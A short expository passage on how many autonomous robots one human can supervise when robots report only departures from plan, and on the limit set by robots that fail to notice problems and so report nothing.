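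Command allows one person to oversee more robots. If each robot reports only departures from its plan, about once every 20 minutes, and each report takes a minute to handle, the formula gives a limit of up to 21 robots per person instead of six. But these reports depend on the robot detecting that something is wrong. A robot that mistakes a shallow puddle for deep water may report a detour with a false reason, but if it mistakes deep water for a puddle, it will drive in without reporting anything. Commanders therefore still need to check on robots that report no problems, and the time this takes reduces the number they can oversee.
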